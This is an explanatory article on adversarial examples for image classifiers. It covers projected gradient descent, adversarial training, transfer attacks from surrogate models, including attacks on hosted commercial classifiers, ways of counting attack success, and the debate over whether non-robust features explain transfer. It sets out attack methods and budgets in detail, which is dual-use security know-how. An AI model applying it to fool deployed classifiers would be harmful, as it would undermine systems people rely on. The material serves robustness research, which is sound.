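# Why adversarial attacks transfer between models, and why models trained without non-robust features resist them

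## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually it is a photograph with every pixel changed by an amount too small to notice, which makes an image classifier label it as an unrelated object. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can compute the alteration directly. Often the attacker doesn't need the parameters, because an example computed on one model frequently fools a second model with a different design and different training data. Researchers call this transfer, or transferability.

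Transfer matters for security because keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't stop an attacker from training a similar model, called a surrogate, and building attacks on it. It is also puzzling, since two separately trained models have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. A leading explanation is that both have learned the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. If so, a model trained to ignore those patterns should resist attacks built on a normally trained surrogate. Testing this requires some notation and a standard way to count successful attacks, though the counting method is not fully settled.

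### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image classifier is a function f, with adjustable parameters θ, that takes an image x and returns a label. To the classifier an image is a list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. There are 784 of them for a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, 3,072 for a thumbnail photograph in CIFAR-10, and about 150,000 for an ImageNet photograph resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the model gives high probability to the correct label y and large when it doesn't. (Cross-entropy, the common choice, is minus the logarithm of that probability.)

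An attacker uses the same loss but tries to increase it by changing the image while holding θ fixed. The input gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Raising each value slightly where its entry is positive and lowering it slightly where the entry is negative increases the loss and pushes the image towards a wrong label.

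The change, δ, has to stay small, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ in whichever norm the experimenter has chosen. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may alter every value in the image by up to ε, while under an L2 budget the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. Budgets in different norms aren't directly comparable. For example, moving all 150,528 values of a resized ImageNet photograph by 4/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1.

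Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because image files typically store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 4/255, an attack can change a stored value of 120 to any value from 116 to 124. With ε = 16/255, the range is 104 to 136. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred transfer attacks, follows common practice and allows 16/255. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) limits attackers to 4/255, the budget used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. An attack can succeed often at one budget and rarely at the other, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its ε.

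### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method. It spends the whole L∞ budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. For a two-class logistic regression this is exactly the worst change available. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the image moves, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

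xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image xₜ.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep it a legal pixel value.
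5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used seven steps of two pixel levels each on CIFAR-10, with a limit of eight levels on the total change to each pixel. Seven steps in one direction would change a pixel by fourteen levels, so the projection is needed to keep the attack within the limit.

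PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. As a check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients gains little by searching longer, though the researchers concede that gradient methods could miss isolated points with higher loss.

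Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack picks a label t in advance and tries to produce that one. The one-step version, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the untargeted formula, replaces y with t and flips the sign, so that the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label:

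x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Targeted attacks transfer much less readily than untargeted ones. One method in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients. When it was run on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the untargeted version succeeded against VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 96.8% of images. The targeted version succeeded on 27.2%, even though targeted attacks got 300 steps and untargeted ones only ten.

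### Adversarial training

Standard training minimises the loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst images an attacker could make from them. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces (E stands for the average over the data). For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current model, then updates θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attack on the next batch uses the updated model.

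Adversarial training produces a model that is only partly robust and is less accurate on clean images. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with standard training, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3%. Under a direct 20-step PGD attack with a budget of eight levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. The loss of accuracy on clean images distorts many published comparisons of transfer.

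### What the attacker can see

The damage an attack does depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the target model, the one the attacker wants to fool. With full access (the "white-box" setting), the attacker runs PGD on the target itself.

An attacker without that access can use a surrogate model, also called a proxy or substitute. The attacker has trained or downloaded this model for the same task and can inspect it completely. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on the surrogate and submits the finished image to the target, which is not used to compute the perturbation. A query attack sends trial images to the target and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. Some targets return a score for every label, while others return only the top label, which gives the attacker less information. The literature often calls both kinds of attack "black-box", which is unhelpful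 here because a defence that stops one does not necessarily stop the other.

On CIFAR-10, PGD was much less effective against the robust network of Mądry and colleagues when the attacker lacked direct access to it. Seven-step PGD run directly on the network cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack, run on a surrogate with only standard training, left the robust network's accuracy at 86.0%, even though the surrogate shared its architecture.

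### How researchers found transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, then showed the altered images to other networks. To rule out shared training images as the cause of transfer, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each.

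Adversarial examples that always fooled the surrogate network they were made on caused only 5.9% errors on a second network of the same design, trained on the other half of the data. The second network made 2.1% errors on clean test images. This transfer was weak, but the search had deliberately stopped at the smallest change that fooled the surrogate. Enlarging the same perturbations from a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the second network's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

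A year later Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They attacked a deep network on MNIST and tested a much simpler linear classifier on the resulting examples. The linear classifier gave the same wrong label to 54.6% of the examples that fooled the deep network. The researchers cautioned that the models' different error rates largely drove this number. The two models gave the same label to 84.6% of the examples that both got wrong.

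Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer beyond neural networks. They built adversarial examples on a logistic regression model trained on MNIST, and a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. Both are older kinds of classifier that work quite differently from a neural network. Their deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of examples depending on the surrogate. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to collect labels for training a surrogate and then attacking from the surrogate alone. This method falls between a query attack and a pure transfer attack. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%.

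These early results established that transfer happens, but their numbers don't carry over to photographs. In their comparison across model types, Papernot and colleagues set ε at 0.25, about 64 pixel levels, for most of the surrogates. Perturbations this large are tolerable on MNIST because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, its images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read the digits.

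### Three ways to count a success

Suppose an attacker uses one surrogate model to make 100 adversarial images and tests them on two targets, a standard model A and an adversarially trained model B. The counts below are invented.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 95 | 60 |
| Correct before, wrong after | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong before, a different wrong label after | 1 | 6 |
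| Wrong before, correct after | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong before, same wrong label after | 4 | 32 |
| **Accuracy under attack** | 75% | 59% |
| **Share of predictions changed** | 21% | 11% |
| **Success on images first classified correctly** | 20 of 95 (21%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

B is the weaker model if judged by accuracy under attack. Many papers would report the same result as an "attack success rate" of 41% for B and 25% for A. But B had 40 images wrong before the attack, which changed only three of its correct answers to wrong ones. The error rate under attack equals the clean error rate, plus the share of answers the attack made wrong, minus the share it accidentally corrected. An attack that does nothing therefore still scores the target's clean error rate. Since adversarial training usually raises clean error, this measure is biased against the models whose resistance is in question.

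For this reason, Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions, so a useless attack scores zero. But this measure also counts a switch from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one, as a success. Eight of B's eleven changed predictions are of those two kinds.

Counting only images that the target first classified correctly avoids both problems and best fits the usual definition of an adversarial example. Its weakness is that each target gets a different set of images, and B's sixty are probably the easier ones. The cleanest comparison keeps only images that every model in the study classifies correctly, but this makes the test set smaller and easier.

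Papers aren't always consistent about which of these they use. Papernot and colleagues define transfer by changed predictions but report misclassification rates. They also start from examples made to fool the surrogate, so their rates include few attacks that failed on it. Wang and colleagues define an adversarial example as one made from an image the target classified correctly, but they count every wrong answer in their success rate.

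The bias shows up in real data. One of the models Szegedy and colleagues tested, a heavily constrained linear classifier, misclassified 21.2% of its unmodified training images and 21.1% of the adversarial versions made using a small neural network. The adversarial examples essentially did not transfer, but reading 21.1% as a success rate would suggest moderate transfer.

The 2026 benchmark seems to have the same problem on a larger scale. Its basic iterative attack, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, scored 39.7% against an adversarially trained target, higher than against any of the seven standard targets. These included VGG-16, at 36.5%, and a vision transformer (whose design is quite different from a convolutional network's), at 7.5%. A stronger attack raised the transformer's figure to 31.9% but the adversarially trained model's only to 41.9%, which suggests that most of the latter figure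 is clean error, not evidence that adversarial training made the model more vulnerable.

Targeted attacks support that reading, because ordinary mistakes rarely produce the label an attacker has picked, and nearly all targeted attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the same model. Some attacks did fool it often, though. One targeted method reached 45.2%, and one untargeted method, which retrains the surrogate first, reached 70.8%, well above what ordinary mistakes could plausibly explain.

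### Current practice

Wang and colleagues test attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, by default with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, against seven other standard models and five defences. The basic iterative attack fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time but the vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. The best gradient-based attack they tested, with the same surrogate and budget, fooled that transformer 68.4% of the time. The basic attack scored low because it was fitted too closely to ResNet-50, not because the transformer had any special protection, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model is resistant. They also found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones that the newer attacks' inventors had left out of their comparisons.

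Some of their more mundane advice also affects the results. They recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, since a real attacker has to submit a file and the format rounds off fractional pixel values. They also recommend using the updated ResNet weights in the software library torchvision, which come from training with heavier image augmentation and resist attack better. Two papers that attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking different models if one of them used the older weights.

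Djilani and colleagues argue that at least ten of the main theories of why attacks transfer, including the non-robust-features account, rest on incomplete tests, because those tests used large attack budgets, small architectures and targets without serious defences. They don't claim that this refutes any of the theories, many of which had the best tests available at the time.

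## Non-robust features: definition and evidence

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed the non-robust-features account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that standard image datasets contain non-robust features, which people can't make out, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use them because they improve its predictions. To test this, they altered standard training sets, trained new networks on them, and measured how well those networks classified ordinary photographs.

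### What counts as a feature

The formal definitions assume two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a single number. It could measure how furry the picture looks or be the output of one unit deep inside a network. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look stronger.

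A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means the feature tends to be positive on images of one class and negative on images of the other. The number ρ is a lower limit on the correlation between the feature and the class. With this scaling, the correlation can't exceed 1.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if it stays useful when an attacker interferes:

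E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, such as every change with an L2 norm of at most ε, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. The attacker chooses the worst change for each image separately, and the results are then averaged.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even when γ is zero. This means that, on average, an attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the correct label, not just remove it, so a pattern that was evidence for "cat" becomes evidence against it.

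Linear features show why some useful features are robust and others are not. Suppose f(x) is an image's position along one direction in pixel space, divided by the standard deviation σ of the images' positions so that it has unit variance. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can push any image a distance ε along that direction, which lowers y · f(x) by ε/σ. A feature with usefulness ρ on unmodified images therefore has usefulness ρ − ε/σ under attack. With ρ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, this is 0.5 if σ is 5 and −1.4 if σ is 0.25. When σ is small, the images barely differ along the direction, so a small push is enough to reverse the feature's correlation with the label. Robustness also depends on the budget, since at ε = 4 even the feature with σ = 5 would fail.

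In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features. Standard training puts weight on any feature that correlates with the label, and its loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out a loophole in the definition. Suppose a robust feature that predicts the label is added to a fragile one unrelated to the label. The sum still correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing only the fragile part, so the sum counts as useful and non-robust. If all non-robust features were like this, the fragile patterns would predict nothing by themselves, and the account would lose most of its interest. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such features, but answer that their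 experiments with wrong labels rule out, in practice, the possibility that all non-robust features are like this.

### A training set made from robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training data should make a normally trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

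1. Train a ResNet-50 by adversarial training, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y and record the network's penultimate-layer activations, g(x). These are the numbers from which the last layer computes its score for each label.
3. Pick another training image, x₀, at random and without regard to its label.
4. Alter the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its activations are as close as possible to g(x). The total change has no limit, though every pixel must keep a legal value.
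5. Store the resulting image with the label y.

The gradient descent starts from an unrelated image, x₀, so that the features the robust model ignores have no connection with y and a new network can't learn anything from them. This holds only if the gradient descent doesn't change those features, which Ilyas and colleagues assume.

They then used standard training to train a new network on the finished set and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a normally trained network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under direct attack at two L2 budgets.

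| How the network was trained | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, robust model as filter | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, standard model as filter | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the "robustified" set instead of the original, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy under attack at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. Ordinary training can therefore produce fairly robust networks, depending on the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result to argue against any theory that blames vulnerability on one ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, whatever the dataset.

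The control images mostly resemble the unrelated starting image x₀, so a picture that looks like a ship may carry the label "dog". A network trained on these pictures still classified 87.7% of real test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained architectures different from the one used as the filter, so it is unlikely that the altered images simply encode the original network's weights.

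A network trained on the robustified set is less robust than the model used to build the set, with 48.2% accuracy under attack against 82.5%. Some of this gap is due to ordinary overfitting. Under attack at the smaller budget, the new network kept 77.3% accuracy on the altered images it had trained on, 62.5% on altered images made from the test set, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues also tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second kind of attack, and accuracy fell by no more than two points.

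Those attacks all measured the change in the L2 norm, the same norm the filtering model had trained against. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the dataset and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At the L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the original 21.9%. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.4% under AutoAttack and 14.4% under PGD. Lower accuracy is expected here, because that L∞ budget permits an L2 change of up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image. All of these figures are far below what adversarial training achieves, and Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that filtering the data is a poor substitute for it.

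### Two training sets with the wrong labels

The results from the robustified set show that removing some features helps models resist adversarial attacks, but not that the removed features can predict labels by themselves. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made training sets in which only the non-robust features were meant to agree with the labels.

The experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* started with a normally trained ResNet-50 and a target class t for each training image. PGD changed each image slightly until the network classified it as t, and the altered image was stored with the label t. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, or about two levels out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. To a person, the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong. A new network was trained from scratch on these pairs and then tested on ordinary photographs with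 their correct labels.

The two sets differ in how t is chosen. In the random set, t is equally likely to be any class. In the fixed set, t is always the class listed after the image's original class, so every image from class 3 gets the label 4, and images from the last class get the label of the first. Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal categories into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

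| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 original categories are dog breeds. If the test images follow the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Training on either relabelled set should not favour that answer, because the random labels are evenly spread and the fixed labels assign every dog to another class. CIFAR-10 is still the clearer test because a classifier can't score as high on it by always giving the same answer.

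The fixed set is much stronger evidence because every picture that looks like a cat carries the same non-cat label. A network that learned from shapes and colours would learn the shifted labels and get almost every real test image wrong. Ilyas and colleagues scored the network against both the true and the shifted labels. It agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted ones on 16.2%. When they built the fixed set from a robust model instead, it agreed with the true labels on 5.8% and with the shifted ones on 65.5%. The outcome therefore depends on the kind of model used to make the perturbations, as the account predicts.

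The experiment shows that a network can learn non-robust features, will sometimes rely on them instead of visible content, and can then use them on unaltered photographs. These percentages don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on such features. PGD ran for 100 steps to make the features for class t as strong as the budget allowed, so they were probably more prominent in the altered images than in natural ones.

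Engstrom and colleagues explain why that last step matters. If adversarial examples were only bugs, the original network would have put weight on some quirk of its training images that doesn't help classify new ones. PGD would exploit the quirk, and a second network trained on the altered images would learn it too. But the second network would do no better than chance on real test images, because the quirk is useless there. The same reasoning closes the loophole in the definition, because an attack on one of Goh's mixed features would change only its useless part, which wouldn't help the second network on real images either.

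Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to check for overfitting to the old one. The network trained on fixed labels scored 44% and the one trained on random labels scored 55%. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict.

Ilyas et al. (2019) conclude that some adversarial examples work by reversing features that predict the label, so fixing the bugs in a model won't remove all adversarial examples. They don't claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they accept that Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that don't.

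### Leakage of robust features

A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly but can't reverse it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that these shifts might explain the result on the random set. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can move it by 0.1. The feature is clearly robust. Its correlation with randomly assigned labels is zero, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. This makes the correlation slightly positive, and a network could learn from it which sign means "cat".

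To see how much this matters, Goh trained a linear model on CIFAR-10 to be robust and took its ten linear features, whose robustness he could verify by calculation. He then trained a classifier on the relabelled sets using only those features. Its accuracy on real test images was 23.5% when trained on the random set and 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed set.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The correct figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Counting only accuracy above the 10% that guessing gives, leakage then accounts for at least a quarter of what the network learned from the random set. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since a deep network could probably extract more information than ten linear features can. Another result in the original paper suggests a similar amount of leakage. When Ilyas and colleagues built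 the random set from a robust model, whose perturbations should contain few non-robust features, a network trained on it still reached 25.2%.

On the fixed set, the same small shifts in robust features are too weak to help, because those features start out strongly correlated with the wrong answer and a shift of 0.1 can't overcome that. Ilyas and colleagues say they designed the fixed set partly for this reason, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly drive most of its result. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, which is best treated as a mixture of robust and non-robust effects.

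### Learning from a model's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a different doubt by showing that a network can learn from entirely wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all unmodified and mislabelled, reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

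In another of Wallace's experiments, a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, so that a dress might get the label "8". A second network trained only on the mislabelled clothes then classified 91.0% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which a new model learns an old model's behaviour by training on the old model's outputs. He sees the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues as another case of distillation. On his view, their labels carry information about the trained model whose predictions they came from, so a new model can learn from them without the perturbations.

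Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own view. Their experiments work across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights and must be learning the same features. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained model called a horse in a field a frog because it had learned something crude, such as that green backgrounds mean frogs. A new model trained on the mistake learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true. They also point out that a new model doesn't always learn anything from another model's wrong answers, since training on Nakkiran's adversarial examples didn't recover the original classifier.

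Wallace's result shows that success with wrong labels isn't enough to prove that perturbations contain features. A model can mislabel an unaltered image because of something in the image, and a new model can learn from that. This doesn't explain the result on the fixed set, where the assigned label depends only on the true class. Without the perturbations, that set would be the original data with its class names shifted by one, and a network trained on it would learn the shifted names. The information that let the network trained on the perturbed set predict the true labels must therefore have come from the perturbations.

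Wallace also gives a toy example that is harder to reconcile with the reply. He trained a small network on 32 random points in the plane with random labels, so there was no general pattern to learn. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of those points with the wrong labels, still classified 23 of the original 32 correctly. Adversarial examples can evidently carry a decision boundary from one network to another even when it reflects no real pattern. But this test used the same 32 points that the first network had memorised. The CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks, so a boundary that merely fitted the training images wouldn't have scored well on them.

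### Usefulness outside supervised classification

Li and colleagues object to the word "useful". They argue that a real feature should help under many ways of learning, as an edge or a colour does, while a meaningless pattern can help with classification if it happens to correlate with a label. They compare such a pattern to a backdoor, a mark that someone plants in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a chosen class.

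They made robust and non-robust training sets with the activation-matching method and trained networks on them in four ways. One was supervised classification. The other three learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on its internal outputs, then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on the original images.

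On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.14 with diffusion. For the robust set, it was 0.88 with supervised training and 0.86 with diffusion.

These results have a fairly mundane explanation. An image in the non-robust set looks like one object and carries the label of another. A method trained to fill in missing patches will learn about the object it can reconstruct, and its training doesn't reward keeping a faint pattern that accounts for hardly any of the pixels. Poor accuracy then shows that these methods don't learn the pattern, but the pattern may still predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a useful feature correlate with the label, so the disagreement between the two papers on this point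 is partly about the meaning of "useful". The comparison with backdoors also fails in one respect, because the networks trained on relabelled sets did well on ordinary test images, which don't contain a planted mark.

A further experiment on transfer does limit the account. Li and colleagues built adversarial examples on networks trained in each of the four ways and tested them on the others. Attacks transferred well among three architectures (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception) when all had supervised training, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Non-robust features therefore can't be a property of the images alone that every competent network will find. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed in 2019 that some of these features might be learnable only by certain architectures, but the training objective seems to matter more.

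### Why perturbations contain class information

None of these experiments explains how a perturbation that looks like noise comes to hold information about a class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked this out for a simple case. They studied a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that as lists of numbers they hardly correlate with one another. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such a network, after very long training, classifies a new image z by the sign of

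F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures the similarity between z and training image xₙ, yₙ is that image's label, and the λₙ are positive weights. The network adds the weighted similarities to images in one class and subtracts the weighted similarities to images in the other.

An attacker raises this score fastest by moving the image in the direction Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ, which is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. The perturbation looks like noise because it consists of thousands of faint, overlapping images, but it contains information about both classes.

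The score of a second network trained on the perturbed images has two parts. One comes from the mislabelled images, and the other comes from the perturbations and is proportional to F(z), the original network's score. With random labels, the first part largely cancels out as the number of images N grows. For a typical test image, the second part becomes larger than the first by a factor of roughly √N, and the second network then gives the same answers as the original. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few particular training images.

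Kumano and colleagues also considered perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. A network trained on these images can still classify natural images, even though its training set contained none. The noise has no natural image content, so the result can't depend on a real horse in the background of a frog picture labelled "horse", or on the kind of content that Wallace's mislabelled pictures relied on.

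The proof requires very small perturbations, unlimited training time and near-orthogonal images. Later the same year, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) dropped all three requirements in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Their result holds for any data distribution, but it needs a very wide hidden layer, whose width grows with the square of the number of pixel values. Taken literally, that is more than nine million units for a CIFAR-10 image, though about 100 were enough in their experiments on artificial Gaussian data. The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images. The two networks provably agree on any image far enough from both decision boundaries, provided that the idealised versions of their scores have the same sign. The paper also cites a newer CIFAR-10 experiment in which a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples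 reached 77% accuracy on the real test set.

These theorems support the claim that perturbations carry class features, but they don't establish that the features are non-robust. Kumano and colleagues say in the earlier paper that they don't address that question. That paper's main theorem on matching predictions also assumes random labels, the version of the experiment that is open to Goh's objection. For flipped labels, the two-class equivalent of the fixed set, they had to add the assumption that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features.

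## From shared features to transfer: the argument and a worked example

Non-robust features can explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks, if standard networks learn these features and the perturbations carry them. Ilyas and colleagues reason that the features belong to the data, so two networks trained on separate samples from the same source will probably learn similar ones and be fooled by the same perturbations. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a talk on the same research, Mądry makes the stronger claim that features are a property of datasets, not of models. He also says that robust models can use only robust features, a further premise needed to explain why these models resist transferred attacks.

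### Four premises and two conclusions

The full argument has four premises:

1. Standard models use non-robust features, because standard training gives weight to any pattern that predicts the label.
2. Separately trained standard models learn similar non-robust features.
3. An attack on a standard surrogate works mainly by reversing those features, not by exploiting quirks of that one network.
4. A robust model barely uses non-robust features, so reversing them hardly changes its output.

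The first three premises lead to the conclusion that an attack built on one standard model will often fool another. Such an attack will seldom fool a robust model. This second conclusion depends only on the claims that attacks reverse non-robust features and that robust models barely use them, so it would hold even if standard models shared no non-robust features.

Evidence for one conclusion is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. An attack that exploits a quirk of its surrogate will fail against both robust and standard targets, so a robust model's resistance is weak evidence unless the same attack also fools standard models. Neither conclusion applies to an attacker who queries the target, because that attacker can find its weaknesses without relying on a surrogate's features.

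| Premise | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Standard models use non-robust features | Training on relabelled images |
| Separately trained models learn similar ones | Transfer across architectures and training objectives, shared pretraining, slightly robust surrogates |
| Attacks reverse these features | Rival explanations of transfer, attacks built not to transfer |
| Robust models barely use them | Comparisons of defensive training methods, attacks from standard surrogates on robust targets |

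### How well supported the premises are

The relabelled datasets are the main evidence that standard models use non-robust features. Mądry describes a two-class version where PGD pushes each CIFAR-10 dog towards "cat" and each cat towards "dog", and every image gets the label of the other animal. As in the fixed set, the visible content is paired with the wrong label. A network trained on these images still classified 78% of real test images correctly.

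In a linear classifier, researchers can read the weights directly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. The researchers warn that when training data are limited, some fragile features may come from noise. Such features would presumably differ between training samples, so they wouldn't explain transfer.

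Most of this evidence comes from small images of everyday objects and digits. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the same claim about medical images. It compares a standard classifier with a robust one, both trained on OrganSMNIST, a set of small abdominal CT images. The pixels that most influenced the robust classifier made more anatomical sense than those that influenced the standard one. That fits the account, though a picture of influential pixels doesn't show that the fragile patterns predict anything.

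The evidence that models learn similar features is more mixed. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that the directions in which an attacker can fool different models overlap significantly. Non-robust features would explain the overlap. But Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, so the overlap must depend on more than the dataset.

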